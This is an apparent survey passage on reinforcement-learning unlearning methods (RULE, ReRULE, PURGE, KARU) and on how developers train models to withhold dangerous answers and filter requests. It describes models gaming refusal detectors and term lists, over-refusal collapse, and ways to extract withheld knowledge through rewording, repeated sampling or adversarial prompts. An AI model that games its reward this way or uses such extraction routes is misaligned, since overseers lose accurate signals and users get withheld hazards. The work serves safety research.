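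According to the paper's full title, RULE "Achieves Forget-retain Pareto Optimality", meaning that no rival in the comparison is better at both forgetting and retaining. This is a weaker standard than it sounds. SimNPO also meets it in the same table, because the methods that forget more than SimNPO retain less.

Zhang and colleagues also argue mathematically that RULE should make fewer mistakes than supervised training on refusals. They compare upper bounds on the two error rates, and in the supervised method's bound they assume that it might refuse every permitted question, because it never trains on any. That assumption would not be justified for a supervised method that included boundary questions. The argument therefore supports training on boundary questions more than it supports reinforcement learning.

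On Llama 3.1 8B, RULE reached a forget score of 33.9 and a neighbour score of 68.9. It is unclear how these scores compare with those of other methods on that model, because the published results for the original model and all the other methods are identical to those for Llama 3.

RULE did better on the Harry Potter part of MUSE, which the researchers ran on the older Llama 2 7B. The model's score for reciting the books fell from 58.4 to 0, its score on questions about them fell from 63.9 to 0.9, and its score on material it should keep barely changed, from 55.2 to 55.6. RULE used 2.9% of the forget and retain data. Gradient ascent also reduced both scores on the books to 0, but it reduced the score on material to keep to 0 as well. NPO with a penalty on drift scored 67.3 on the material to keep, but still scored 45.4 on questions about the books.

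### Replaying the hard cases

GRPO wastes computation once training is well under way. The model soon handles the easy questions correctly in all eight answers, so those groups of answers provide no training signal, but the model keeps generating them. The harder questions still produce mistakes, but the training program uses each group of answers to them only once before discarding it.

*Replay What Matters* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026), which shares three researchers with RULE, introduces ReRULE, a version that keeps those groups for later. It stores any group whose average reward falls below a threshold, 0.4 for Harry Potter and 0.6 for RWKU. After a number of ordinary steps, each new step also trains on 32 stored groups. Because an earlier version of the model wrote the stored answers, ReRULE weights each one by the ratio of its current probability to its original probability,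 within limits. A stored group in which all eight answers earned 0 would still give the model nothing to learn from, so the benefit has to come from questions that the model got right once or twice.

On RWKU the gains were small. The forget score, where lower is better, improved from 27.7 to 24.2, and the neighbour score rose from 73.7 to 74.1, but naturalness dropped from 89.1 to 82.1. On TOFU, which tests knowledge of invented authors, ReRULE forgot no better than RULE and retained slightly less of the knowledge it was meant to keep. Pang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of hard questions in TOFU. Training took roughly 4% to 11% longer.

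ReRULE's main result is on Harry Potter, where it raised the score for retained knowledge from 46.3 under RULE to 56.2. But the 46.3 comes from the ReRULE paper's own run of RULE. The original RULE paper reported 55.6 with the same model and benchmark, and ReRULE improves on that by only 0.6. In a control experiment, storing random groups instead of hard cases left the score at 46.3, which supports choosing hard cases. The safest reading is that RULE's results vary a lot between runs and that replay may make a bad run less likely.

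In some hard cases, a person who knew the books well could not tell from the wording whether the model should refuse. For example, the model is supposed to refuse when asked how long Snape has been teaching at Hogwarts, but answer when asked for the name of the dragon that Hagrid kept illegally.

### Refusing too much

Neighbour scores understate how bad this problem feels to a user, because they mix refusals with wrong answers. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) counts refusals directly, for a method that doesn't use RL. Of 4,000 answers to permitted questions close to the forgotten topics, 4.2% were refusals or broke down into repeated refusal words. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, Iceland's fishing disputes with Britain. So an average can hide a subject that the model has become much too cautious about, which for a biology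 lock might be ordinary virology.

The same problem occurs in models that handle images. The first stage of *ASRU* (2026) steers the model's internal activations to produce refusals, but the steered model also refuses permitted questions. *ASRU* likewise uses a boundary set and GRPO to correct this.

Reinforcement learning can leave a model refusing every question. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a study of RL on trivia questions, used one dataset where grading against the answer key wrongly marked 37–39% of correct answers as incorrect because their wording differed. Four of six training runs on Qwen models ended with a model that said "I don't know" to every question. When the researchers forced these models to answer, they were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% before training. Excessive refusal training may damage a model's access to what it knows, as well as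 its willingness to answer. However, a developer could hardly sell a model in that state, and the low accuracy doesn't show that the facts are gone from the weights.

### Refusing too little

RULE's average forget score hides a difference between plain questions and adversarial prompts. With GRPO, the score fell from 70.3 to 16.8 on plain questions, but only from 74.7 to 38.3 on adversarial prompts. The drop was therefore about two-thirds as large on the kind of prompts used by the people the training is supposed to stop.

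Someone can also draw out withheld knowledge by asking the same question many times. Researchers often test a model by always taking its most probable next word, which gives one fixed answer, but a deployed model usually picks its words with some randomness. A model that leaks in 1% of its answers will pass most single tests, but someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one leak. *Leak@k* (2025) found that existing unlearning methods leak in this way on TOFU, MUSE's news articles and WMDP. It also proposes a remedy, which is also called RULE, but one version's leakage score on the news articles still rises from 0.15 with the fewest samples to 0.68 with the most.

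The published results of the study of repeated sampling do not include Zhang and colleagues' RULE, but the way GRPO works gives reason to expect rare leaks. When a model refuses 999 times in 1,000, fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight responses contain a leak. In the other groups, every response earns the same reward for refusing. Training then almost stops, for the same reason that it fails to start without a warm start.

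### Matching the refusal template

A model can also earn the reward for refusing without refusing. RULE's list of phrases agreed with human judgement in over 95% of the training answers that the researchers sampled, but the patterns are loose. Taken literally, one of them matches any text in which "not" comes somewhere before "certain", so the sentence "Rowling was not an instant success, but she is certainly famous now" would count as a refusal and lose half its reward. On a forbidden question, an answer that leaked information would earn the reward for refusing if it matched a pattern by the same kind of accident.

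Balbastre and colleagues used a trained classifier instead of a list of phrases to detect refusals, and their models learned to exploit its errors. One version, rewarded for refusing, replied to a question about Marlon Brando's acting technique with "This method is transformative", which the classifier accepted as a refusal. Another was rewarded for not refusing. When asked about Karl Marx, it wrote several paragraphs about its programming and its respect for the law without answering the question, and the classifier accepted this as a helpful reply.

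Using a language model as the judge would catch crude tricks like these, but it can make mistakes of its own. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* studied judges that kept rejecting correct answers to one type of question about countries. Models trained with these judges refused 83% of new questions of this type, all of which the original model had answered correctly at least 31 times out of 32. Models whose judges rejected just as many answers at random refused 42%, and models trained with the answer key refused 3%.

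## Rewarding silence about forbidden terms, and scoring single words

Instead of rewarding refusals, a developer can reward a model for keeping certain words out of its answers, whatever it writes in their place, or score each word of an answer separately.

### From toxic text to memorised text

The approach began with offensive language. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used RL to make a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, write less toxic text. The model continues many prompts, and Google's Perspective service scores each continuation from 0 (toxic) to 1 (harmless). The training program sorts the continuations into five equal groups by score and puts a marker in front of each prompt showing its continuation's group. The model then learns to predict the text of all five groups, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. After training, the developer puts the best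 group's marker in front of every prompt.

In 25 tries at a prompt, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation 52% of the time, and the version trained with Quark did so 3.5% of the time. Perspective both supplied the reward and scored the results, which favors Quark. Human raters saw a smaller difference, judging Quark's text less toxic in 21% of comparisons and GPT-2's less toxic in 7%.

The paper calls this unlearning, but Quark also trains the model on the worst continuations, under the marker of the worst group. The model therefore keeps the ability to write toxic text, and anyone who could choose the marker could presumably bring it out, much as a password brings out the hidden ability in the models that Greenblatt and colleagues built.

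DeMem (Kassem, Mahmoud and Saad, 2023) applied RL to text that a model had memorised. According to Zaradoukas and colleagues, it rewards the model for moving away from the original wording while keeping the meaning. This helps against word-for-word copying but not with hazardous knowledge, because the meaning it keeps is the hazardous part.

### PURGE and its list of 50 terms

In January 2026 Zaradoukas and colleagues published PURGE (Policy Unlearning through Relative Group Erasure), which tries to suppress a model's knowledge of a subject by suppressing the words associated with it. To make a model forget a famous person, they ask it questions about that person and pass its answers to GPT-4, which picks out identifying names, titles and places. They check the list by hand and keep 50 terms. They then train the model with GRPO, giving an answer a reward of 1 if it contains none of the terms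 and 0 if it contains any.

Unlike RULE, the method that rewards refusals, PURGE has no warm start and no boundary questions. Only its penalty for drift protects the model's other knowledge.

The main test used Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, and the famous people in RWKU. NPO, the gentler form of gradient ascent, is included here for comparison.

| Test | Original | PURGE | NPO |
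|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden facts, fill-in-the-blank (lower is better) | 48.3 | 42.8 | 29.6 |
| Forbidden facts, plain questions (lower is better) | 52.3 | 42.2 | 25.7 |
| Forbidden facts, adversarial prompts (lower is better) | 60.1 | 48.1 | 36.9 |
| Neighbouring facts, fill-in-the-blank | 49.8 | 51.3 | 43.1 |
| Neighbouring facts, plain questions | 53.8 | 52.5 | 45.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.0 | 64.4 | 68.3 |
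| Fluency | 133.6 | 140.9 | 133.2 |

The abstract reports "11% unlearning effectiveness" and 98% of utility preserved, but the paper doesn't derive either figure. The 11% roughly matches the average drop, in points, on plain questions and adversarial prompts. The 98% may come from the three general tests on which the model got worse, by 2.2 points on average. An 11% effect is small, and the PURGE model still gives much of the forbidden information. NPO produces 11 to 17 points more forgetting on each test, but it also does more damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts.

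Two other headline figures are calculated differently from each other. The 12.02% gain in adversarial robustness is a 12-point drop in the score on adversarial prompts, which is 20% of the original score. The 5.48% gain in fluency is a relative increase, from 133.6 to 140.9. "Fluency" here means the variety of word pairs and triples in the model's answers to general instructions. A low score indicates that the model repeats itself, but a score above the original model's is not obviously an improvement, since random words would also score well.

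The paper also says that PURGE needs up to 46 times fewer tokens (word fragments) per person than rival methods. This figure compares the sizes of the forget sets and apparently leaves out the answers the model writes during RL. The paper acknowledges that a smaller forget set needs more passes.

PURGE did badly on TOFU's forget quality score, which comes closest to testing whether knowledge was removed. The score measures how hard it is to distinguish the unlearned model from one that never trained on the invented authors, and the ideal is 1. PURGE scored about 10⁻¹⁹, against 10⁻²² for a model with no unlearning and 10⁻⁶ for the best method tested.

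### What the two theorems guarantee

Zaradoukas and colleagues support PURGE with two theorems. According to one, the probability of using a forbidden term shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in every round of training. If that proportion were 1%, at most about 0.7% of the original probability would remain after 500 rounds.

The proof assumes that each update makes every forbidden answer less probable by at least this proportion, but GRPO doesn't ensure that. For example, a group in which every answer contains a forbidden term provides no training signal. Clipping limits how far an update can usefully go but sets no minimum. The paper also has a weaker version of the theorem, meant to be more realistic, in which some of the original model's behaviour keeps mixing back in. It guarantees only that the model will end up leaking no more than it did originally. Zaradoukas and colleagues count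 this version as confirmed if the average reward rises at all.

The other theorem bounds the loss of utility. For any measure of quality between 0 and 1, the average change is at most √(D/2), where D is the model's KL divergence from the original. The measured divergence was about 0.05, which gives √0.025 ≈ 0.158, or a loss of at most 16 points. The losses in tests were all below 4 points.

This guarantee is also weaker than it looks. The theorem needs the drift on questions the model should still answer, but the reported drift was logged during training, on questions about the person to forget. The same inequality limits how much training can change the answers to those questions. Whether an answer contains a forbidden term is also a measure between 0 and 1, so a drift of 0.05 would stop the leak rate from falling by more than 16 percentage points. The figure also looks like an average per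 word fragment, since the training formula estimates drift one fragment at a time, whereas the theorem needs the total for a whole answer. At 0.05 per fragment, an answer of 40 fragments would have a drift of 2, and the resulting bound of √(2/2) = 1 allows any loss.

Even a sound proof that the model stops using certain words would not show that it has lost the facts. The paper's own examples illustrate this:

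- When asked for Stephen King's first novel, the PURGE model answered *The Sun Also Rises*, which is by Ernest Hemingway.
- When asked which pen name the author of *The Stand* used, it answered "Stephen King". The right answer is Richard Bachman, but the model has just revealed that it knows who wrote *The Stand*.
- When asked for the singer Marie Osmond's debut single, "Paper Roses", it answered "Paper Rosie".

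The last answer avoids the exact terms on the list. These changed responses are confident false statements, and a user cannot tell that the model is withholding anything. The paper presents them as more accurate, but its limitations section acknowledges that PURGE may only have made the knowledge hard to retrieve.

### Partial credit for fewer forbidden terms

A reward of 0 or 1 gives an answer with one forbidden term the same score as an answer with ten. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving three members of the PURGE team, tests a reward of exp(−n/τ), where n is the number of forbidden terms in the answer. With τ at 0.5, the best setting they tried, an answer with no forbidden terms earns 1, one term earns 0.14 and two earn 0.02. The model can now learn from a group in which every answer contains forbidden terms, as long as some contain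 fewer than others.

They also tried weighting the terms with PageRank, the method Google devised to rank web pages. They linked terms with similar meanings and gave the most weight to those closely connected with the target's name. For King, *The Shining* and *The Stand* rank high. An answer with two central terms might earn a reward of 0, while one with two marginal terms might earn 0.8.

The PageRank version lowered the average forget score by 37% in 500 steps, while the 0-or-1 reward took 1,500 steps to do the same. By step 1,500 the PageRank version was ahead by only about 2 points, and results for individual people varied by 14 points or more. According to the abstract, both new rewards consistently beat the 0-or-1 reward, but the counting reward finished slightly behind it on all three forget tests. Partial credit seems to speed up training without making the model forget much more.

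*Beyond Binary Rewards* reran PURGE and got different results from the first paper, although the model and the benchmark were the same. Before any unlearning, Phi-3 Mini scored 65.7 on the fill-in-the-blank sentences, compared with 48.3 in the first paper. PURGE then lowered this score to 37.2, a far larger drop than the first paper reported. But it also lowered the score on neighbouring facts from 60.4 to 45.8, where the first paper had reported a slight gain. It is hard to say how well PURGE works when its inventors' two measurements differ this much.

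### KARU and the word that carries the fact

Suppose a model answers a question with "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*." Only the last word gives away the fact, and the rest is ordinary English the model should keep using. Training on a single score for the whole answer penalizes every word equally. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Should LLMs Forget* that words carrying knowledge make up less than 10% of a typical answer on the RWKU benchmark, so most of the training signal goes to the other words.

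Their method, KARU (Knowledge Association Reinforcement Unlearning), released in October 2026, scores words individually. The ideal reward for a word would be −log(p/q), where p is its probability under the current model and q is its probability under a model that never learned the fact. If *Carrie* has a probability of 80% under the current model and 1% under the second model, the reward is −4.4. The second model isn't available, so KARU keeps only the sign of the reward. For a forbidden question, a word that carries knowledge gets −1, a word from a stock refusal gets +1 and any other word gets 0. For a permitted question, the signs reverse.

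A program that recognises names finds the knowledge-carrying words in the forget set before training. Each word's effective score is the sum of the rewards from that word to the end of the answer, so the words that lead up to *Carrie* share its penalty, and the method is less precise than it sounds. The stated rules also treat a name repeated from the question as part of a refusal, so the model can earn a reward for writing "Stephen King" whether or not it then refuses.

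Penalising one title may just move the probability to another, as when PURGE's model settled on *The Sun Also Rises*. KARU therefore also rewards high entropy at the point where the fact would appear. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. To find out how high it is when the model doesn't know the answer, Xu and colleagues compared 50 real facts with 50 invented ones. The average entropy was 1.42 for the real facts, equivalent to an even choice among about 4 words, and 3.96 for the invented ones, equivalent to an even choice among about 52.

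The third component protects nearby facts. Xu and colleagues found that unlearning does the most damage to permitted questions that the model represents similarly to the forbidden ones. KARU ranks the permitted questions by this similarity and trains the model on the closest ones more often. In the GRPO version for RWKU, the closest question appears in training about four times as often as a distant one, and the extra weight shrinks to zero a tenth of the way down the ranking.

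Xu and colleagues started from RULE's warm-started Llama 3 8B and added the three components one at a time.

| Version, trained with GRPO | Forget score (lower is better) | Adversarial prompts only (lower is better) | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULE | 32.5 | 41.1 | 71.9 |
| With word-level rewards | 25.6 | 36.2 | 70.4 |
| With flattening as well | 22.1 | 31.5 | 65.3 |
| Full KARU | 22.6 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

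The word-level rewards account for most of the improvement. Flattening lowers the forget score further but also lowers the score on neighbouring knowledge by 5 points, which the extra practice then restores. The full method cuts RULE's forget score by 30.5%, and by 33% on Qwen2.5 7B. It takes 1.43 minutes per step instead of 1.40.

KARU's 9.9-point gain over RULE is measured against a RULE run with a forget score of 32.5. The original RULE paper reported 27.7, which would cut the gain to 5.1 points. Xu and colleagues don't compare KARU with ReRULE, the version of RULE that replays hard cases, but going by the published scores, KARU forgets slightly more and retains slightly less.

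A bigger concern is that most of the gain is on the easier prompts. KARU's score on plain questions fell to 11.2, but its score on adversarial prompts was still 34.0, slightly worse than NPO's 33.0 in the same tests. Xu and colleagues also noticed that the model's predictions changed mainly for the first fragment of a name and little for the later ones. A user who supplies the beginning of the answer might therefore get the rest, although the researchers did not test this.

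### Refusing, avoiding terms and acting uncertain

These rewards leave a user with different impressions of what the model knows, and each has its own loopholes.

| Reward | What the user sees | How a model can earn it and still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse (RULE) | An open refusal, which also shows which subject is off limits | Add a stock phrase such as "I'm not certain" and then answer anyway |
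| Avoid listed terms (PURGE) | Anything without those terms, including confident falsehoods | Misspell or paraphrase, or use a fact that is missing from the list |
| Act uncertain (KARU's flattening) | A vague or varying answer, or a refusal if the training rewards that too | Spread probability over many words but leave the right one on top |

The loophole in the last row exists because entropy doesn't depend on which word is most probable. If *Carrie* has a probability of 5% and hundreds of other words share the rest, the prediction is very flat, but a program that always takes the most probable word will still print *Carrie*. KARU's penalty on the word *Carrie* should make this less likely.

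Balbastre and colleagues provide the best direct comparison, because they trained the same Qwen models on the same ten people with four different rewards, after a warm start. The first reward used PURGE's lists of terms. The second used the same lists but scored answers higher if a classifier did not label them as refusals. The third simply rewarded refusals. The fourth used a language model as a judge, which gave full marks only to answers that offered useful information on a related, broader topic and revealed nothing about the person. A separate judge then examined answers to new questions. The table gives the median share of answers across the ten people.

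| Reward | Leaks, 0.5 billion weights | Leaks, 7 billion weights | Refuses or avoids the topic, 0.5 billion | Refuses or avoids the topic, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid listed terms | 2.5% | 50% | 98% | 18% |
| Avoid listed terms without refusing | 58% | 37% | 20% | 46% |
| Refuse | 0% | 7% | 100% | 95% |
| Discuss a broader topic | 1% | 2% | 71% | 78% |

The reward for avoiding terms had opposite effects on the smallest and largest models. The smallest avoided the 50 terms by saying nothing useful. The largest kept answering, and half of its answers revealed facts about the person without using the listed terms. PURGE's reward is 1 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

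Broad answers look best here, with few leaks at either size. However, the warm start had already trained the models to give this kind of answer, so the comparison favors this reward. The answers are also less helpful than the label suggests. The instructions for writing the warm-start examples asked for background that "does not help answer the original question", so someone who asks about Karl Marx's influence may get a paragraph about something else. A plain refusal might annoy the user less, and it is more honest about what the model is doing. The judge's scale also has loopholes, since an answer that leaks nothing and tells the user nothing useful can still earn 0.4 out of 1.

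None of these experiments involved hazardous knowledge. Quark dealt with toxicity, sentiment and repetition, and DeMem with memorised text. The PURGE team, Xu and colleagues, and Balbastre and colleagues all used facts about famous people. The PURGE team also used facts about invented authors, and Xu and colleagues also used the MUSE benchmark.

The methods that depend on lists of names would probably transfer badly to hazardous knowledge. A fact about a celebrity is usually a name, a title or a place, which a program can find and penalise. A laboratory method is mostly a sequence of ordinary verbs and quantities, and the names it does contain also appear in vaccine research. WMDP might not show whether such a method had worked, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question with "B" without using a forbidden term.

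## How AI developers train deployed models to withhold dangerous answers

A company that runs a model for the public needs it to withhold information on too many subjects for a list of forbidden terms to cover. So its staff write a policy on what the model may say, and collect both prompts it should answer and prompts it shouldn't. A second model then scores the answers against the policy, and those scores serve as the reward in RL. OpenAI has published three versions of this procedure since 2024.

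### Rule-based rewards

The earliest of them, from Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, was a response to problems with human raters. When OpenAI asked people to rank answers to users who mentioned self-harm, some raters favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. Raters fill gaps in their instructions with their own preferences, and collecting new ratings after every policy change is slow and expensive.

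Mu and colleagues wrote two policies. One defines which requests count as unsafe in four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The other assigns each kind of request a short refusal, a gentler refusal or compliance. They trained the model on about 6,700 conversations, including boundary cases such as a request to classify a hateful text, which the model should fulfil.

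Language models answer narrow questions more accurately than they apply a long policy, so the researchers broke the policies into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental", and had a judge model estimate the probability that each was true. They labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the judge's instructions. The largest judge was right on 93.6% of the statements and the smallest on 43.8%. They chose a judge with no safety training because it identified forbidden content more precisely.

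The reward for an answer is a weighted sum:

total reward = R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R is a score for helpfulness alone, from a model trained on human ratings. The φs are the judge's probabilities and some combinations of them, and the ws are weights. For requests that call for a short refusal, N is 20. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four answers to each prompt, for example a perfect refusal, two clumsy refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. Each better answer's total was supposed to exceed each worse one's by at least 1. If the perfect refusal scores 2.0 and the forbidden answer 1.5, the shortfall is 0.5. A program adjusted the weights to reduce the sum of these shortfalls, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Without the added terms, the helpfulness score did not rank a perfect refusal above the forbidden content.

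The table compares a model trained only to be helpful with one trained on human safety ratings and one trained on the rules. The 790 unsafe prompts come from WildChat, a public collection. People judged the refusals of permitted prompts. GPQA is a test of difficult science questions.

| Training | Unsafe prompts that yield no forbidden content | Permitted prompts not refused | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
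| Helpfulness only | 69.3% | 98.1% | 75.9% | 38.5% |
| Human safety ratings | 99.8% | 84.7% | 75.6% | 39.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 96.0% | 97.0% | 74.4% | 38.8% |

The paper's main measure combines safety and willingness to answer. The model trained on rules scored 97.1 on it, and the model trained on human ratings scored 91.7. But the model with no safety training also beat the model trained on human ratings, scoring 95.8, because the measure penalizes refusing an innocent question about as much as answering a dangerous one. On the WildChat prompts, the model trained on rules produced forbidden content 4% of the time, roughly twenty times as often as the model trained on human ratings. Accepting more forbidden content in exchange for fewer refusals might be sensible for erotic fiction, but it would be a poor choice for pathogens.

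Mu and colleagues also tried RL without first showing the model example refusals. The resulting model was safe but refused too often. RULE barely worked without its warm start. This is probably because its model almost never refused beforehand, whereas OpenAI's helpful-only model already avoided forbidden content on most unsafe prompts.

### Deliberative alignment

Under rule-based rewards, the policy affects the model only through the scores its answers receive. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the text of the policy. OpenAI used this method for o1 and o3, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

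*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how a model is trained to withhold dangerous answers. Each prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, with its own written specification. A reasoning model receives the prompt and the specification, is told to consult the specification, and writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge with access to the specification discards unsafe examples. The developer then removes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the specification without seeing it. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward depends on whether the model was right to refuse.

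o3 still made odd mistakes. Yuan and colleagues gave it two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. One was worded like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The other began "Tell me how to", and o3 reasoned that it was a request for help with a weapon and refused. The model had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, which a user can disguise by rewording the question.

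### Safe-completions

OpenAI addressed this in GPT-5 by scoring the harm in the model's answer instead of the intent in the prompt. Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it would make it materially easier to cause harm, for instance by giving step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. If a user asks how car thieves work, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods. Intent still matters when it is clear. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even a question that the policy would otherwise allow.

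Training again starts with supervised fine-tuning. The examples now teach three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. The RL stage then uses a very simple reward:

r = h · s

Here s is a safety score from 0 (a severe or definite violation) to 1 (full compliance with the policy), and h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. An answer can get a high h by doing what the user asked or offering useful alternatives. The invented scores below show how the formula works on a request for dangerous detail.

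| Answer | s | h | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete working instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A general answer with one detail too many | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| A general answer within the policy | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| A refusal with reasons and alternatives | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| "I can't help with that." | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Yuan and colleagues say that the model should be as helpful as possible while "strictly adhering" to the policy, but multiplying the scores doesn't guarantee that it will adhere. In the table, the slightly unsafe answer gets a higher combined score than the safe one. Whether that happens in practice depends on how much the safety judge lowers the score for small violations.

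Both scores also depend only on the prompt and the final answer, so a model would lose no points for working out the dangerous details in its reasoning if it left them out of its answer. Safe-completion training is therefore clearly a lock, since it rewards the model for withholding those details.

In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one with rewards for correct refusals and one with safe-completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. This comparison is more realistic, but it is less informative because the models differ in many other respects. The main test used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each.

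The automatic judges rated GPT-5 safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and by 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled experiment, safety improved on dual-use prompts and stayed about the same on the rest, with a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a scale of 1 to 4. That gain is less impressive than it sounds, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a response with concrete alternatives scores 3, and the training explicitly rewarded alternatives.

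Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties.

The evidence on biology is more mixed. Yuan and colleagues used 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless. In the controlled experiment, safe-completions made the model about half a point more helpful but no safer. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, and the judge rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the controlled result suggests that much of the increase in safe answers came from differences between the two models other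 than safe-completions.

Some later work, such as *ALTSTEER* (2026), aims to make refusals more constructive while preserving the boundary between refusing and answering.

### A model that refuses and a model that doesn't know

None of these methods is designed to make the model less knowledgeable. In the results from Mu and colleagues, the share of unsafe prompts that yielded forbidden content fell from 31% to 4%, while the GPQA score stayed at about 39%. (The training covered erotica and hate speech more than science, so nobody would expect much change on GPQA.)

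A made-up example shows that a model's refusal rate can change without its knowledge changing, and vice versa. Suppose a model scores 80% on WMDP's biology questions and would give a usable answer to 80% of dangerous requests. One developer trains it to refuse 99% of such requests. Its WMDP score stays at 80% because the questions look like an ordinary exam, so the model still answers them. Another developer removes most of the knowledge without teaching the model to refuse anything. Now suppose someone finds a way of wording requests that cuts the first model's refusal rate to 40%.

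| | Trained to refuse | Knowledge mostly removed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on dangerous requests | 99% | 0% |
| WMDP biology | 80% | 30% |
| Usable answers to 1,000 requests | 8 | 50 |
| Usable answers with the new wording | 480 | 50 |

The first model would score nearly perfectly on a test of refusals and the second very poorly, but WMDP would reverse their ranking. The first model is safer with ordinary users, giving them 8 usable answers compared with the second model's 50. That advantage disappears once somebody gets past the refusals.

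*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports tests by Scale AI on 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyberattacks. The two best closed models broke the rules less than 1% of the time, and the leading open-weight model did so 44% of the time. These figures don't measure how capable each model is at hacking.

News coverage sometimes confuses blocking access to a model's capabilities with removing them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June with safeguards that block certain requests. But Anthropic told CyberScoop that Fable 5 is the "same underlying model" as Mythos 5, which it offers without some of those safeguards. Fable 5 therefore has the cyber capabilities, and its safeguards send cyber requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

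To measure a model's ability separately from its refusals, developers test versions without the safeguards. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models for this purpose, and OpenAI made a helpful-only version of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, by rewarding it for answering.

### Developers that say they reduced an ability

When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that the model was less capable at cybersecurity than Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". Anthropic did not state in the announcement what method it used, how large any effect was, or whether the efforts worked.

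The test scores don't show whether the training reduced Opus 4.7's cyber ability. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, its predecessor Opus 4.6 scored 73.8% and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi likewise described its cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, which would normally make a model better at finding vulnerabilities too, so the training may have cancelled a gain. Only a comparison with the same model trained without these efforts could show whether it did, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't include one.

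Moonshot, a Chinese developer, made a similar statement about its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

Anthropic described a more modest approach for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. The model's cyber skills grew anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives these results, all with the safeguards off.

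| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits of Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Attempts that produced a full Firefox exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Open-source targets where the model made some progress (OSS-Fuzz) | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits of those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Simulated multi-stage operations completed (CyScenarioBench) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

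Anthropic attributes the rise to general improvement, which is plausible because writing an exploit draws on the same skills as difficult programming. Opus 5 almost matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version on simulated networks and found a smaller gap, judging the two models "similarly capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat the newer Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document. If hacking ability improves with general ability, leaving out the specialised training delays it only briefly.

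Anthropic announced that Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 on all the company's life-science tests, including by 10.2 points on an organic chemistry benchmark. It also treats Opus 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic calls this a cautious assumption, because it is hard to be sure. Customers want much of the same knowledge for research, so the company relies on controlling access to it.

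### Why developers add filters

A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into a model or what comes out, and can block it. For cybersecurity, Anthropic filters in two stages. A small program called a probe reads the model's internal activations in every conversation and flags suspicious conversations. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and its result and the probe's together determine whether to block them.

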